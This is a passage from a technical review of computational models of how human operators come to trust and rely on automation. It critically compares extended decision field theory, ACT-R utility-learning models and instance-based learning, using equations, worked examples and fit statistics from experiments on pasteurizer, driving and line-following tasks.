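Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, developed a model of automated driving that resembles EDFT but has no mode-dependence. They list eight models of reliance, including their own, and EDFT is one of only three that combine continuously varying mental states with a discrete choice of mode. Their model follows trust, perceived risk and mental workload. At each second, the new value of each state depends on its old value and on the complexity of the road. The trust equation, for example, is

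T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

where d(k) is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and a, b and c are constants for each driver. The driver uses the automation if trust is above one threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third.

Trust, risk and workload each have a single threshold, whereas preference in EDFT has one threshold for leaving a mode and another for returning to it. A given combination of the three states therefore always puts the driver in the same mode, whatever the previous mode was. Any reluctance to switch must come from slow changes in the states.

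Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to 16 people in a driving simulator. The participants didn't know it, but the automation never made an error, so changes in its capability could not have caused changes in trust. For 13 of the 16, the fitted model matched the driver's mode more than 80 per cent of the time. That figure slightly overstates the model's success, because in three of those 13 cases the model never changed mode. As a harder test, the researchers took the seven participants whom the model had described best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for four of the seven, and for one of these four the model predicted all three occasions on which the driver took over.

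The equations for trust, risk and workload are the same whether the automation is on or off. In the model, a driver who has taken over therefore regains trust at the same rate as one who is watching the car steer itself. This assumption made the model easier to fit, because the researchers could estimate these equations separately from the thresholds. They plan to drop the assumption in later work to find out whether differences between the two modes explain why the present model describes some drivers badly. For one participant, the model matched the driver's mode only 52 per cent of the time.

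## How well does extended decision field theory fit what operators did?

Gao and Lee tested EDFT against a single experiment, which Katrina See ran for her 2002 master's thesis at the University of Iowa. See worked in the same department as Gao and Lee, and later wrote *Trust in Automation* with Lee. Her experiment used a later version of the pasteurizer to examine whether sound could help people supervise an automatic process.

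Twenty-four people took part. Half heard continuous, informative sound and half heard unrelated noise. On the first day they trained and ran six trials without faults. On the second day they ran six normal trials and then ten in which either automatic or manual control had a fault that grew larger with each trial. The third day followed the same plan with the fault in the other mode. Some operators had the automation faults first and others had the manual faults first, so the two sound conditions and two fault orders made four groups of six.

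Gao and Lee used the last 28 trials: two normal ones, ten with faults, six more normal ones, and ten with faults in the other mode. They ran 100 simulated operators through the same sequence. For each trial, they calculated what percentage of operators had spent each share of the time on automatic control, from none to all of it. They then compared the real and simulated distributions, and correlated the model's trust and self-confidence with the real operators' average ratings.

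| Group | Variance in reliance explained | Correlation for trust | Correlation for self-confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, automation faults first | 74% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Sound, automation faults first | 77% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Noise, manual faults first | 77% | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Sound, manual faults first | 79% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With only six people in a group, even a perfect model would fall well short of 100 per cent. If each operator had an even chance of using the automation on a trial, the percentage who used it would typically differ from the expected 50 by about 20 points through chance alone. Figures between 74 and 79 per cent may therefore be close to the best any model could do with these data.

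### Which parts of the model does the fit depend on?

Gao and Lee also varied the parameters one at a time and recorded how the fit changed. They did this for the group that heard informative sound and encountered the manual faults first. For that group, the chosen settings explain 79 per cent of the variance.

| Change to the model | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
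| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Trust and self-confidence ignore beliefs (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust and self-confidence match beliefs at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly transparent interface (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Almost opaque interface (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No noise (σ² = 0) | 48% |
| Much more noise (σ² = 1) | 65% |
| No starting bias (z = 0) | 77% |
| Strong starting bias towards manual (z = −0.8) | 75% |
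| Strong starting bias towards automatic (z = 0.8) | 29% |

The threshold matters most to the fit. Real operators nearly always ran a whole trial in one mode. Without a threshold, simulated operators change mode whenever noise pushes preference across zero, so many of them split each trial between the two modes. With a threshold of 0.7, they never leave the mode they started in.

When s = 0, new evidence does not change trust or self-confidence, and after a few trials the simulated operators are equally likely to be in either mode, whatever faults the plant has. This version still explains 38 per cent of the variance, presumably because the simulated operators, like real ones, stay in one mode for the whole trial. Roughly half of the 79 per cent therefore comes from this all-or-nothing pattern, and the other half from responding to faults.

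A threshold on preference can produce all-or-nothing control, but these data would look the same if operators decided once at the start of each four-minute trial and kept to that decision. They would also look the same if operators disliked the effort of switching.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the threshold for going back to automation. Every trial began on automatic, so operators who had spent the previous trial working by hand went back to automation without choosing it. This reset removed much of the inertia that the model is meant to explain.

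The threshold's size matters only relative to the noise. If it had stayed at 0.27 when σ² rose to 1, the noise in preference would have been about five times the threshold, and simulated operators would have switched almost as often as with no threshold. Such a model seems unlikely to explain 65 per cent of the variance. Gao and Lee probably let the threshold grow with the noise, as their formula requires, although they describe the other parameters as fixed.

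### Did trust have to change gradually?

The check with s = 1 removes only the second of EDFT's two stages of averaging, the one between belief and trust. Belief still changes gradually because b₁ remains at 2, and trust now moves with it. So although the fit falls by only two percentage points, this check does not show that gradual trust is unnecessary. The check with b₁ = 1 removes the first stage and keeps the second. For a mode whose performance is visible, both versions give the same average course of trust, which may be why their fits are so similar (77 and 80 per cent).

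The data therefore give no reason to include two stages of averaging. Gao and Lee do not report a version with b₁ and s both equal to 1, in which trust would follow capability immediately, so it is unknown whether the data require even one stage.

This experiment was also poorly suited to detecting slow changes in trust. Simulated operators could switch several times within a trial, so each trial must have included several updates. If there were ten, trust would complete more than 99 per cent of its adjustment to a sudden change by the end of the trial, even with both stages of averaging at the values for informative sound. Averages over a whole trial would barely show the delay. Gao and Lee took s = 0.5 from Lee and Moray's earlier work, where each step was a whole trial. Applying the same value several times per trial makes trust change much faster than it did in the original data.

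The order of the faults also makes it hard to see whether trust returned slowly. In the group used for the checks, the automation faults came last and grew worse until the experiment ended, so the automation never recovered. In the groups that met automation faults first, the automation recovered between one day's session and the next. That break could easily hide a slow return of trust, or its effects could be mistaken for one.

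See's results show some evidence of inertia. Gao and Lee report that both trust and reliance lagged less behind automation faults when operators heard informative sound. They represent this with a lower b₁ for the sound groups. Since they chose b₁ partly by how well it fitted the data, the model describes the effect of sound but did not predict it.

### Trust, self-confidence and hidden performance

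The lowest correlation, 0.47, is for self-confidence among operators who heard noise and experienced the manual faults first. Gao and Lee trace much of the mismatch to one participant, whose self-confidence fell sharply as soon as the fault began. One person can strongly affect an average of six, but averages can also hide differences between operators, and the model does not explain why this one reacted differently.

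The higher correlations are encouraging, but a correlation compares only the shape of two curves. If the model's trust were always half of what operators reported, the correlation would still be 1. Trust in these sessions would also be expected to fall during the automation faults and stay higher the rest of the time, so many models given the times of the faults would correlate fairly well with reported trust.

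Changes in self-confidence are more informative. Among operators with informative sound who had the manual faults first, self-confidence dropped only slightly during those faults and rose slightly when they ended. It rose much more later, when faults in the automation led operators to take over manually. EDFT reproduces this pattern because it treats manual control as mode-dependent. Operators using the automation had little chance to notice that manual control had failed, and they learned how well they could do manually only after taking over.

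This is the experiment's best evidence for mode-dependence, and it concerns manual control. The rate at which hidden beliefs fade, b₀, made little difference. Setting it to 50 rather than to a very low or very high value improved the fit by 5 per cent in one group and not at all in the other three. Gao and Lee acknowledge that setting b₀ to 1 would simplify the model, but they keep the parameter because it should matter more where the performance of both modes is hidden.

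The starting bias shows the same asymmetry. A strong bias towards manual control hardly changes the fit, because an operator who begins with too little faith in the automation soon sees it working. But the opposite bias lowers the fit to 29 per cent, because an operator who begins with too little faith in manual control may never try it. The moderate bias of 0.3 that Gao and Lee chose fits only two points better than no bias.

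Gao and Lee found a slower return to mode-dependent automation in simulation. This is probably the model's most useful prediction for designers, but it remains untested on people.

### An S-shaped curve from the model

Gao and Lee checked whether simulated operators would show the same S-shaped relationship as the real ones in Lee and Moray's work. They fitted the function

use = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

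where x is trust minus self-confidence and use is the probability of automatic control, in per cent. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the curve gives 61 per cent, which Gao and Lee attribute to the model's starting bias towards automation. At the two thresholds, −0.27 and +0.27, it gives 28 and 86 per cent.

The logistic curve accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the simulation's own output (R² = 0.97). This shows that the curve describes EDFT's behaviour well, not that EDFT describes people well. The shape is also nearly built into the model. Operators use the automation when their preference has passed the upper threshold and do not use it when their preference has passed the lower one, so average use has to climb from near zero to near 100 per cent. Other choice rules in which a larger advantage makes automation use more likely would produce a similar curve.

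### How much did the modellers choose?

Gao and Lee chose parameter values by following rules from the original theory and by a heuristic search, trying different values and keeping those that fitted well. They then measured the fit on the same 28 trials. They warn that their settings might not be the best available, and setting b₁ to 1 did fit slightly better. They rejected that value because the pasteurizer's interface was not perfectly transparent.

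Fitting and testing a model on the same data can make it look better than it is. In Jeevanandam and Jain's study of automated driving, a model fitted to one participant's whole drive matched the driver's mode 91 per cent of the time. When they fitted it to the first half of the drive and tested it on the second, the figure fell to 41 per cent. For another participant, it fell from 84 to 36 per cent. The first participant had reported no changes in workload during the first half, so that half contained no data for estimating how workload would change later. EDFT has fewer parameters and was fitted to two orders of faults with the same settings, which makes it harder to overfit. But without a similar test, nobody knows how much worse its fit would be on new data.

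The model is also given the capability of both modes in every trial, which operators had to discover for themselves. With that information, any model that gradually moves its operators towards the better mode would follow the broad pattern of the data. A sensible comparison would give the same information to a simple trust-updating model, add a rule for choosing once per trial, and measure how much variance the model explains. Gao and Lee compare EDFT with several other computational models, including neural networks, but only by discussing what each one represents.

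Group distributions can't show whether individual operators differ in lasting ways. All 100 simulated operators have the same parameters, and noise creates all the differences between them. Suppose half of a group uses manual control in each of ten trials. The same people might be using it every time because they have always preferred it, or different people might be using it each time. The distributions would look the same either way, but EDFT requires the second explanation, whereas Lee and Moray's earlier equation included lasting individual biases.

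Gao and Lee accept that a good fit is not enough to justify a model, so they defend their use of six parameters by arguing that each represents a particular psychological process. Four come from the original theory, and the two new ones, b₁ and b₀, are needed to link one decision to the next. They also point out that only five of the six are free.

The second reason is weak, because Gao and Lee chose the multiplier of 1.9 in their threshold formula because it reproduced the data well, which makes it effectively a free parameter. Counting the separate values of b₁ and σ² for sound and noise, they set seven numbers knowing See's results and took an eighth, s, from earlier research. That is still modest for a model that predicts trust and self-confidence as well as reliance. The checks suggest that a simpler model, with no starting bias and a single stage of averaging, might do as well. But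 each check changed only one parameter, so the effect of removing several together is unknown.

They acknowledge that faults are a poor measure of capability when outside disturbances strongly affect performance, and that many real systems do not divide neatly into automatic and manual modes. They also call for tests on a large set of data from different tasks.

### After 2006

In 2006, Gao, Lee and Zhang applied EDFT to situations where several operators each have their own automation. An early version of the work simulates two suppliers who sell the same product to one retailer. Each can cooperate by limiting production or compete by producing more. Each earns 50 if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one competes, that supplier earns 63 and the other earns 35.

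A supplier who relies on faulty automation may miss the intended level of production. Accidental overproduction looks like competition to the other supplier, who will probably compete in return. In the simulation, cooperation collapsed when the automation failed. It recovered after the repair only if the suppliers shared information about their automation, which let a supplier working by hand learn that the automation was working again. This result extends mode-dependence from one operator to a group, but it too came entirely from simulated operators.

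A limited search of work up to 2026 turned up no study that refits EDFT to new data or independently tests its predictions. Researchers still cite it. For example, *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) presents it as Gao and Lee's finding from the pasteurizer that reliance depends on trust and self-confidence. That dependence is an assumption in EDFT, because the model defines preference as the difference between trust and self-confidence. The evidence for it comes from Lee and Moray's earlier experiments.

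The amount of data EDFT requires may be one obstacle. Jeevanandam and Jain argue that models with random elements, including EDFT, need a lot of data to estimate. Their own model contains no noise, and they can fit it to about eight minutes of one person's driving, even though it has twelve parameters, twice as many as EDFT.

Other model comparisons have also left out EDFT. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Guo and Yang, whose model keeps running totals of good and bad experiences and estimates trust as the good total divided by the sum of both. Each new outcome therefore has less effect as experience accumulates. Guo and Yang's model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's 1992 equation and a later model by Xu and Dudek. The comparison used trust ratings, so including EDFT would not have tested its account of when operators change mode.

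One later finding does count against EDFT's assumption that the operator's own result affects only self-confidence. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that a success by the automation raised trust more when the operator had failed at the same task, with weaker evidence that a failure by the automation lowered trust more when the operator had succeeded. Under EDFT, an automation success should raise trust by the same amount whether the operator succeeded or failed. The model might still predict reliance correctly, because a drop in self-confidence also moves preference towards the automation. But its trust values would be wrong, and to match these ratings it would have to include operators judging the automation partly by comparison with themselves.

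## How does an ACT-R model learn when to use automation?

The simulated operator in an ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) model has to do the task, unlike the simulated operators in EDFT, which never run the plant. It looks at a screen, presses keys, and learns from the results which mode to use.

The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed ACT-R. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes it as a set of modules. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module controls the hands, a goal module tracks intentions, and a declarative module retrieves facts from memory. Each module puts its results in a buffer, a store that holds one item at a time.

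Production rules connect the modules. They are if-then rules, such as "if the vehicle is to the left of the line, press the right arrow key". A rule can respond only to what is in the buffers, much as people are aware of the object they are looking at but not of everything in view. The modules can all work at the same time, but only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds.

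These standard timings allow detailed predictions. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the pitch of a tone aloud while pressing a key to show where something had appeared on a screen. The spoken answer took 445 milliseconds alone and 456 with the other task, and the key press took 279 milliseconds alone and 283 with the other task. An ACT-R model also shows almost no interference between the tasks, because a tone takes longer to detect than a position, so the two tasks seldom need a rule at the same moment.

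### How rules gain and lose utility

Often the buffers match more than one rule, and ACT-R then chooses between the rules by their utility, a number that changes with experience. After each reward, the utility U of a rule becomes

U(n) = U(n−1) + a[R − U(n−1)]

where R is the reward and a is the learning rate. If a rule starts at 5, a is 0.2 and the reward is 0, utility falls to 4. A second reward of 0 takes it to 3.2.

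This is the equation for simple trust updating, with utility in place of trust and reward in place of the outcome. But each rule has its own utility, and a reward changes the utilities of only the rules that have fired since the previous reward. Experience with the automation therefore doesn't change the utilities of the rules for manual control.

ACT-R measures reward in units of time, and standard ACT-R subtracts the seconds between choosing a rule and receiving the reward (Gall and Frühwirth, 2014, *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*). A rule that leads to success quickly therefore gains more than a slower one. If the delay were a tenth of a second, the two utilities in the example above would be 3.98 and 3.16 instead of 4 and 3.2.

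Earlier versions of ACT-R calculated a rule's utility by multiplying its success rate, taken from counts of successes and failures, by the value of the goal, usually 20 seconds, and subtracting the average time the rule took. If a rule has succeeded 90 per cent of the time, one more failure lowers its utility by about 1.6 points after ten uses but only 0.2 after a hundred. In the current equation, the effect of a failure does not shrink as the rule is used more.

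The rule with the highest utility does not have to win every time. If s is the amount of noise, the probability of choosing rule i is

P(i) = e^(Uᵢ/(s√2)) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/(s√2))

where the sum covers all the matching rules. With utilities of 5 and 4 and s at 0.5, the better rule wins 80 per cent of the time. With no noise it always wins.

### The line-following task

*Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) uses these mechanisms to model people steering a simple simulated vehicle. The operator has to keep the vehicle, a red circle, on a black line that scrolls down the screen at 24 pixels per second. The line can change direction every 48 pixels, or every two seconds.

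In manual mode, the operator steers with the left and right arrow keys. In automatic mode, a program steers along the shortest path through the corners while the operator watches. Pressing the space bar switches between the two. In either mode, some steering commands never reach the vehicle, which then lags behind the line. In this study, a mode's capability is the percentage of commands that get through, which can be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent. The 63 participants did the task for 40 seconds under each of the 25 combinations of manual and automatic capability.

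Participants stayed on the line longer when either mode was more capable. They used the automation more when its capability was high and manual capability was low, and they switched most often when both were low. Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, concluded in *Experimental Investigation of Calibration and Resolution in Human-Automation System Interaction* (2013) that people used the automation adequately but did not react equally to changes in automatic and manual performance.

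### Seeing, steering and switching

The ACT-R model has 11 rules and repeats a short cycle throughout the task. One rule finds the vehicle, and the next finds the nearest corner of the line. The step after that depends on the mode.

In automatic mode, the rule KeepA, which leaves the automation running, competes with ToManual, which starts a switch to manual mode. In manual mode, ToAuto competes with five other rules. Four press or release an arrow key, and the fifth, KeepM, leaves the keys as they are. To switch modes, the simulated operator releases any key it is holding and presses the space bar, and then the cycle begins again.

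With standard ACT-R learning, the simulated operator receives a reward when it finds the vehicle. The reward is 10 if the vehicle is on the line and 0 if it is off. All the rules start with a utility of 5, the learning rate is 0.2 and there is no noise.

Suppose the automation has kept the vehicle on the line for so long that KeepA has a utility of nearly 10, while ToManual, which has never fired, is still at 5. The automation then loses the line. Over four failures, KeepA's utility falls to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and then 4.10. ToManual now has the higher utility, so the simulated operator takes over. Each automatic cycle uses three rules and lasts about 150 milliseconds, so the switch takes a little over half a second.

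Morita and colleagues first checked whether the model could steer. They removed the rule for switching to automatic and compared 1,000 simulated runs with 65 people who had only manual control. The model stayed on the line slightly less than people did, but its performance rose with capability in almost exactly the same way (r² = 0.999).

The automation also did better than manual control at the same capability, both for people and for the model. If 50 per cent of commands get through in each mode, the operator still does better on automatic, because steering by hand involves delays in seeing the line and pressing keys. These delays give automation its advantage in the ACT-R model, but a modeller who put the same two percentages into EDFT would get no preference for either mode.

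### Two problems with standard learning

Key presses take time, so a manual cycle lasts longer than an automatic one and its rules receive fewer rewards in the same time. Suppose an automatic cycle takes 0.15 seconds and a manual cycle takes 0.25. At 10 points a cycle, automatic control yields about 67 points a second and manual control yields 40, even though both keep the vehicle on the line equally well.

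Morita and colleagues corrected this with a reinforcement learning method for rewards that come at varying intervals. If the vehicle is on the line, the reward is 48 times the number of seconds since the last reward. The number 48 is the vehicle's top speed in pixels per second, and an ACT-R module that imitates people's sense of time provides the seconds. In the example, automatic control now earns 7.2 points a cycle and manual control earns 12, so both earn 48 points a second.

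The correction may go too far, because a rule's utility follows the average size of its rewards, not their total. Under the old scheme, both modes in the example would have settled at 10, and manual rules would only have learned more slowly because they were rewarded less often. Under the new scheme, automatic rules settle at 7.2 and manual rules with the longer cycle at 12. Some of the improvement in fit could therefore come from the new scheme favouring manual control.

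The new method also changes the reward when the vehicle is off the line, from 0 to the number of pixels the vehicle has moved sideways since the last reward. If the vehicle is steering constantly for 0.15 seconds, it moves an average of about 2 pixels when 30 per cent of commands get through and 5 when 70 per cent do. So even an operator who has lost the line learns something about how capable the current mode is. Morita and colleagues did not test this change separately from the correction for time.

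The other problem is that standard learning never compares the two modes directly. The utility of KeepA depends on how well the automation has been performing. The competing production, ToManual, fires during a cycle that starts in one mode and ends in the other, so its utility reflects performance in both. An operator could therefore switch to manual control because the automation was performing badly, even if manual control had been performing worse.

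To solve this, Morita and colleagues added a condition for switching. Following EDFT, they treated the utility of KeepA as trust and the utility of KeepM as self-confidence. The simulated operator can switch to manual only if self-confidence is at least as high as trust, and to automatic only if trust is at least as high as self-confidence. Even when the condition is met, the switching rule must still be selected over competing rules.

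For example, suppose trust is 6, self-confidence is 3 and ToManual has a utility of 5. The automation loses the line, and the standard rewards lower trust to 4.8. Without the gate, the simulated operator would take over at once, because 4.8 is less than 5. With the gate, the operator stays with the automation until trust falls below self-confidence, which takes four failures (4.8, 3.84, 3.07, 2.46). An operator who has done badly by hand therefore gives the automation more time to recover.

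### How well the four versions fit

Morita and colleagues ran the model 500 times in each of four versions, with and without each change, and compared the results with those of the 63 participants on three measures. Performance is the proportion of time on the line, and automation use is the proportion of time in automatic mode. In the table, R² measures how closely the model followed the pattern in the participants' results, and the root-mean-square error measures how far its values typically were from theirs.

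| Version | Performance: R² (error) | Automation use: R² (error) | Number of switches: R² (error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard learning | 0.792 (0.135) | 0.462 (0.213) | 0.433 (14.8) |
| Gate only | 0.907 (0.101) | 0.618 (0.149) | 0.612 (11.1) |
| New rewards only | 0.926 (0.107) | 0.794 (0.138) | 0.683 (15.6) |
| Both | 0.969 (0.053) | 0.945 (0.072) | 0.798 (6.0) |

The new rewards improved the fit for automation use the most. Without them, manual capability did not affect how much the simulated operators used the automation, whereas participants used it less when manual control was better. The gate improved the fit less, and adding both raised R² by about the sum of their separate gains, which suggests they fix different problems. The full model's automation use was typically within about 7 percentage points of the participants'.

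Switching was harder to reproduce. With only the new rewards added, the model matched the pattern across conditions better, but its error was slightly larger. Even the full model switched more often than people did, and it was typically off by six switches in a 40-second run.

The gate may be partly responsible, because it opens as soon as trust and self-confidence are equal. EDFT also produced far too many switches without its threshold, so a gate that required a clear difference might help here. Morita and colleagues instead suggest adding emotional processes, such as disappointment when a result is much worse than expected, but they tested neither idea.

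### What is gained over EDFT, and what is untested

Morita and colleagues see EDFT's generality as its strength and its lack of task knowledge as its weakness. Their own model predicts both how well people steer and which mode they use, and each affects the other. A simulated operator that steers badly loses self-confidence and relies more on the automation, which then changes how often the vehicle is on the line. The simulated operator learns what the capabilities are only by seeing where the vehicle is.

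The simulated screen marks the corners of the line because the model needs them to find its way, but participants could not see those marks. The model also took far more work to specify than EDFT, and its steering rules would be no use for controlling the pasteurizer.

The fit is more impressive because Morita and colleagues left the learning rate and noise at their default values. But they chose the rewards and the two changes to ACT-R, and they developed the model over several years on the same task. Their first version, in *Modeling human-automation interaction in a unified cognitive architecture* (2011), represented reliance through the utilities of rules but reproduced only some qualitative features of people's behaviour. Later that year, *Modeling Decision Making on the Use of Automation* added a mechanism that monitored the model's internal state. The 2020 model still needs to be tested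 on new people and a different task.

The model also needs to be tested with capability that changes during a run. Each condition in this experiment had fixed capabilities, so the automation never developed a fault or was repaired. The full model would probably respond oddly to a repair, because trust changes only while the automation is running. If trust had fallen to 2.46 when the operator took over, it would stay there even if the automation could now steer well.

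With the gate, such an operator can return to the automation only after self-confidence has fallen to the same level. If self-confidence has reached 7 and the rewards are still 10 and 0, the vehicle would have to be off the line for five manual cycles in a row before the gate opened. An operator who steered badly would therefore soon try the automation again, but one who steered well might never find out about the repair. In EDFT, such an operator could go back without any failure in manual control, because beliefs about a hidden mode fade.

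The model also doesn't explain differences between people. Every simulated operator starts with the same utilities and learns at the same rate, so runs differ only because the course and the failed commands vary. Participants with different habits or confidence in their own steering would need different settings, which Morita and colleagues did not try to estimate.

### Learning whether to wait for an alarm

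Utility learning can also describe reliance on an automatic warning. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton asked 60 students to operate a drill in a simulated mine. Students earned three minerals a second while they kept the mouse inside a moving box. A second window, hidden behind the first, showed a cart that was sometimes ready to collect. Students earned 100 minerals for responding to a ready cart and lost 50 for responding at the wrong time.

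An automatic system sounded an alarm when it detected a ready cart. Each student used one of four systems, which were equally good at telling ready carts from others but differed in how readily they sounded the alarm. The system that sounded it least readily detected 67 per cent of ready carts and gave a false alarm for 3 per cent of the others. The one that sounded it most readily detected 91 per cent and gave a false alarm for 15 per cent.

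Students checked the cart after about 97 per cent of alarms, whichever system they had, so false alarms did not deter them. Students whose system missed more carts did not check significantly more often without an alarm. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how little students lost by checking, since a wasted two-second check would lose only six minerals, whereas a ready cart was worth 100.

In the ACT-R model, the simulated operator learns whether to wait for the alarm or check without it. Finding a ready cart produces a reward, which raises the utility of actions more the closer they were to that moment. Finding an unready cart produces no reward event, so a false alarm has no immediate effect on utility, whereas in simple trust updating every false alarm would lower trust.

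The model fitted the number of checks after an alarm very well (R² = 0.98), but this is weak evidence for learning. Students responded to nearly every alarm, so the number of checks nearly equaled the number of alarms, and a rule of always responding would fit too. The model fitted checks without an alarm less well (R² = 0.79), and the differences it fitted between the four groups were no larger than chance might produce. A better test would penalize checking, which Zuniga and colleagues planned to do. Their model learned without using ACT-R's memory for past events, and they suggest that such memories may not have mattered in this task.

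### ACT-R models of driving

ACT-R has long been used to model driving, though neither the line-following task nor the mine comes close to real driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of traffic simulation, traces this work to a model by Dario Salvucci that combines steering and speed control with watching the road and deciding when to change lanes. Later researchers added queueing theory to predict how a second task interferes with driving. Another version represents the driver's awareness of the situation and better predicts how quickly people brake.

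Recent work on automated cars mostly concerns what happens when a driver has to take over. Oh, Yun and Myung used ACT-R to predict drivers' mental workload when an automated system fails and hands back control (*Driver behavior and mental workload for takeover safety in automated driving*). Dargahi Nobari (2025) used a model that draws on ACT-R to represent drivers' states and reactions during the change to manual driving (*Modeling human driver in takeover scenarios*). She fitted the model to each person separately and found that including a psychological architecture made its predictions more accurate than a baseline model's.

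These studies could improve a model of reliance by showing how long a takeover takes and how demanding it is. But they leave out the earlier decision to use the automation, and a driver who has been told to take over has little choice about doing so. *CogDriver*, by Wasta, Wu and Ritter, describes an ACT-R model of a driver that makes mistakes, learns and can drive for long periods in a simulator. The model does all the driving itself, but if it had an unreliable automatic mode and a key to switch between manual and automatic driving, researchers could use it to test Morita and colleagues' gate in a much more realistic task.

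## How can memories of past episodes guide reliance?

A utility-learning model summarizes all of an operator's experience with a rule as one number. In instance-based learning (IBL), the simulated operator stores each episode separately and recalls these episodes for each decision, so the memory of a failure can include the circumstances in which it happened.

In *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) developed instance-based learning (IBL) theory for tasks that require a long series of decisions, such as running a water purification plant. They proposed that people begin a new task with rules of thumb and rely more on remembered cases as these build up. They implemented the theory in ACT-R, and later IBL models still use ACT-R's memory equations.

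One study compared IBL directly with utility learning, although not in a task about automation. In *Cognitive Models of Training Principles and the Instance-Based Learning Tool*, Gonzalez describes people watching a simulated radar screen for targets they had memorised. In one model of the task, four search strategies competed through utility learning, and in the other the simulated operator stored instances. The utility-learning model's predictions of people's response times were typically off by 163 milliseconds, and the IBL model's by 69. Gonzalez attributes part of the difference to practice, because ACT-R retrieves a memory faster the more it has been used but always takes 50 milliseconds to apply a rule. She also argues that IBL leaves modellers with fewer decisions, because they don't have to invent a set of strategies for each task.

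### From stored episodes to a choice

An instance is a stored situation, choice and outcome. For the pasteurizer, one might be "cold juice, automatic control, batch burned". For each new decision, the simulated operator estimates the outcome of each option in turn from the instances in memory.

The first step is to work out each memory's activation, which is how available it is. If the operator met or used a memory t₁, t₂ and so on units of time ago, its activation is

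A = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …) + noise

where d is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. Recent use and frequent use both raise activation.

The next step is to compare each remembered situation with the present one. Each feature, such as the temperature of the juice, has a similarity between 0 for an exact match and −1 for the largest possible difference. The match score is

M = A + MP × (sum of the similarities)

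where MP, the mismatch penalty, is normally 1. A poor match makes a memory count for less but does not exclude it.

The match scores then become weights that add up to 1:

P(i) = e^(Mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Mⱼ/τ)

The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the memories are weighted. When it is low, the best-matching memories have nearly all the weight. *Credit Assignment* (2023) gives the usual setting as the activation noise times √2, which is 0.354 with ACT-R's customary noise of 0.25.

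Finally, the operator blends the remembered outcomes x into an expected value,

V = Σᵢ P(i)xᵢ

and takes the option with the best one. *SpeedyIBL* (2021), which presents software for building such models, compares blending to calculating an expected value, with availability in memory in place of true probability. After the choice, the operator stores what happened as a new instance. Nothing in these steps makes the operator repeat a choice out of habit, although some versions of the theory add such a tendency.

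### One failure among successes

Suppose an automatic controller succeeds four times and then fails. Each trial is stored as a separate memory, with a value of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Time is measured in trials, and similarity and noise are ignored for now. At the next decision, the failure is one trial old and the successes are two, three, four and five trials old. With d at 0.5 and τ at 0.354, the weight of a memory t trials old is proportional to t^(−1.41). The failure has a relative weight of 1, and the successes have relative weights of 0.375, 0.212, 0.141 and 0.103, which add up to about 0.83. Expected reliability is therefore 0.83/1.83, or 0.45, although the controller succeeded on four of the five trials.

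The table shows how expected reliability changes as the controller succeeds five more times. It also shows simple trust updating on the same outcomes, starting from a trust of 1. One version uses the learning rate of 0.2 from earlier examples, and the other uses 0.55, which makes trust fall as far as the IBL estimate does.

| Successes since the failure | IBL | Simple updating, a = 0.2 | Simple updating, a = 0.55 |
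| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

By the end, the controller has succeeded on 90 per cent of trials. The IBL operator expected too little of it after the failure but now expects slightly too much. The operator's estimate recovers quickly at first and then more slowly than it would under simple updating with a = 0.55. In simple updating, each new outcome reduces the weight of an old one by the same fraction, whereas in IBL that fraction shrinks as the memory ages, so an old failure fades more and more slowly.

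The result depends heavily on what counts as one memory. If the four successes were identical, a modeller could store them as a single memory with four occurrences. Under the same equations and parameters, that memory would have an activation of 0.80, compared with 0 for the failure, and expected reliability after the failure would be 0.91 instead of 0.45. Real episodes usually differ in some detail, such as how long the task took, and those that differ are stored as separate memories.

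### When there is nothing new to remember

If the operator takes over after the failure and cannot see how the controller is doing, simple trust updating leaves trust unchanged, but the IBL estimate still changes. Immediately after the failure, the latest success is twice as old as the failure, so it counts for much less. Ten trials later, the failure is 11 trials old and the successes are 12 to 15 trials old, so all five memories have similar weights. Expected reliability rises from 0.45 to 0.70 after four trials of manual control and 0.75 after ten, and gradually approaches the success rate of 0.8.

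In EDFT, an operator's belief about a capability they cannot currently observe drifts back towards their first impression, whereas in IBL the estimate drifts back towards the average of the outcomes in memory. If the fault is permanent, an EDFT operator keeps returning to the automation after equally long waits. In IBL, each return adds another failure to memory, so the average falls from 0.8 to 0.67 and then 0.57. An operator who expects to succeed by hand 70 per cent of the time would soon try the automation again only because of random noise.

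No experiment seems to have tested this difference. A researcher could give people different amounts of good experience with a controller, let it fail, hide its performance and measure how long they take to start using it again.

### Telling good conditions from bad

Similarity allows the operator to learn under which conditions automation fails. In the earlier example, the controller works only with warm juice, warm and cold batches alternate, and trust stays close to 0.5 under simple updating. Suppose the operator can see the result of every batch.

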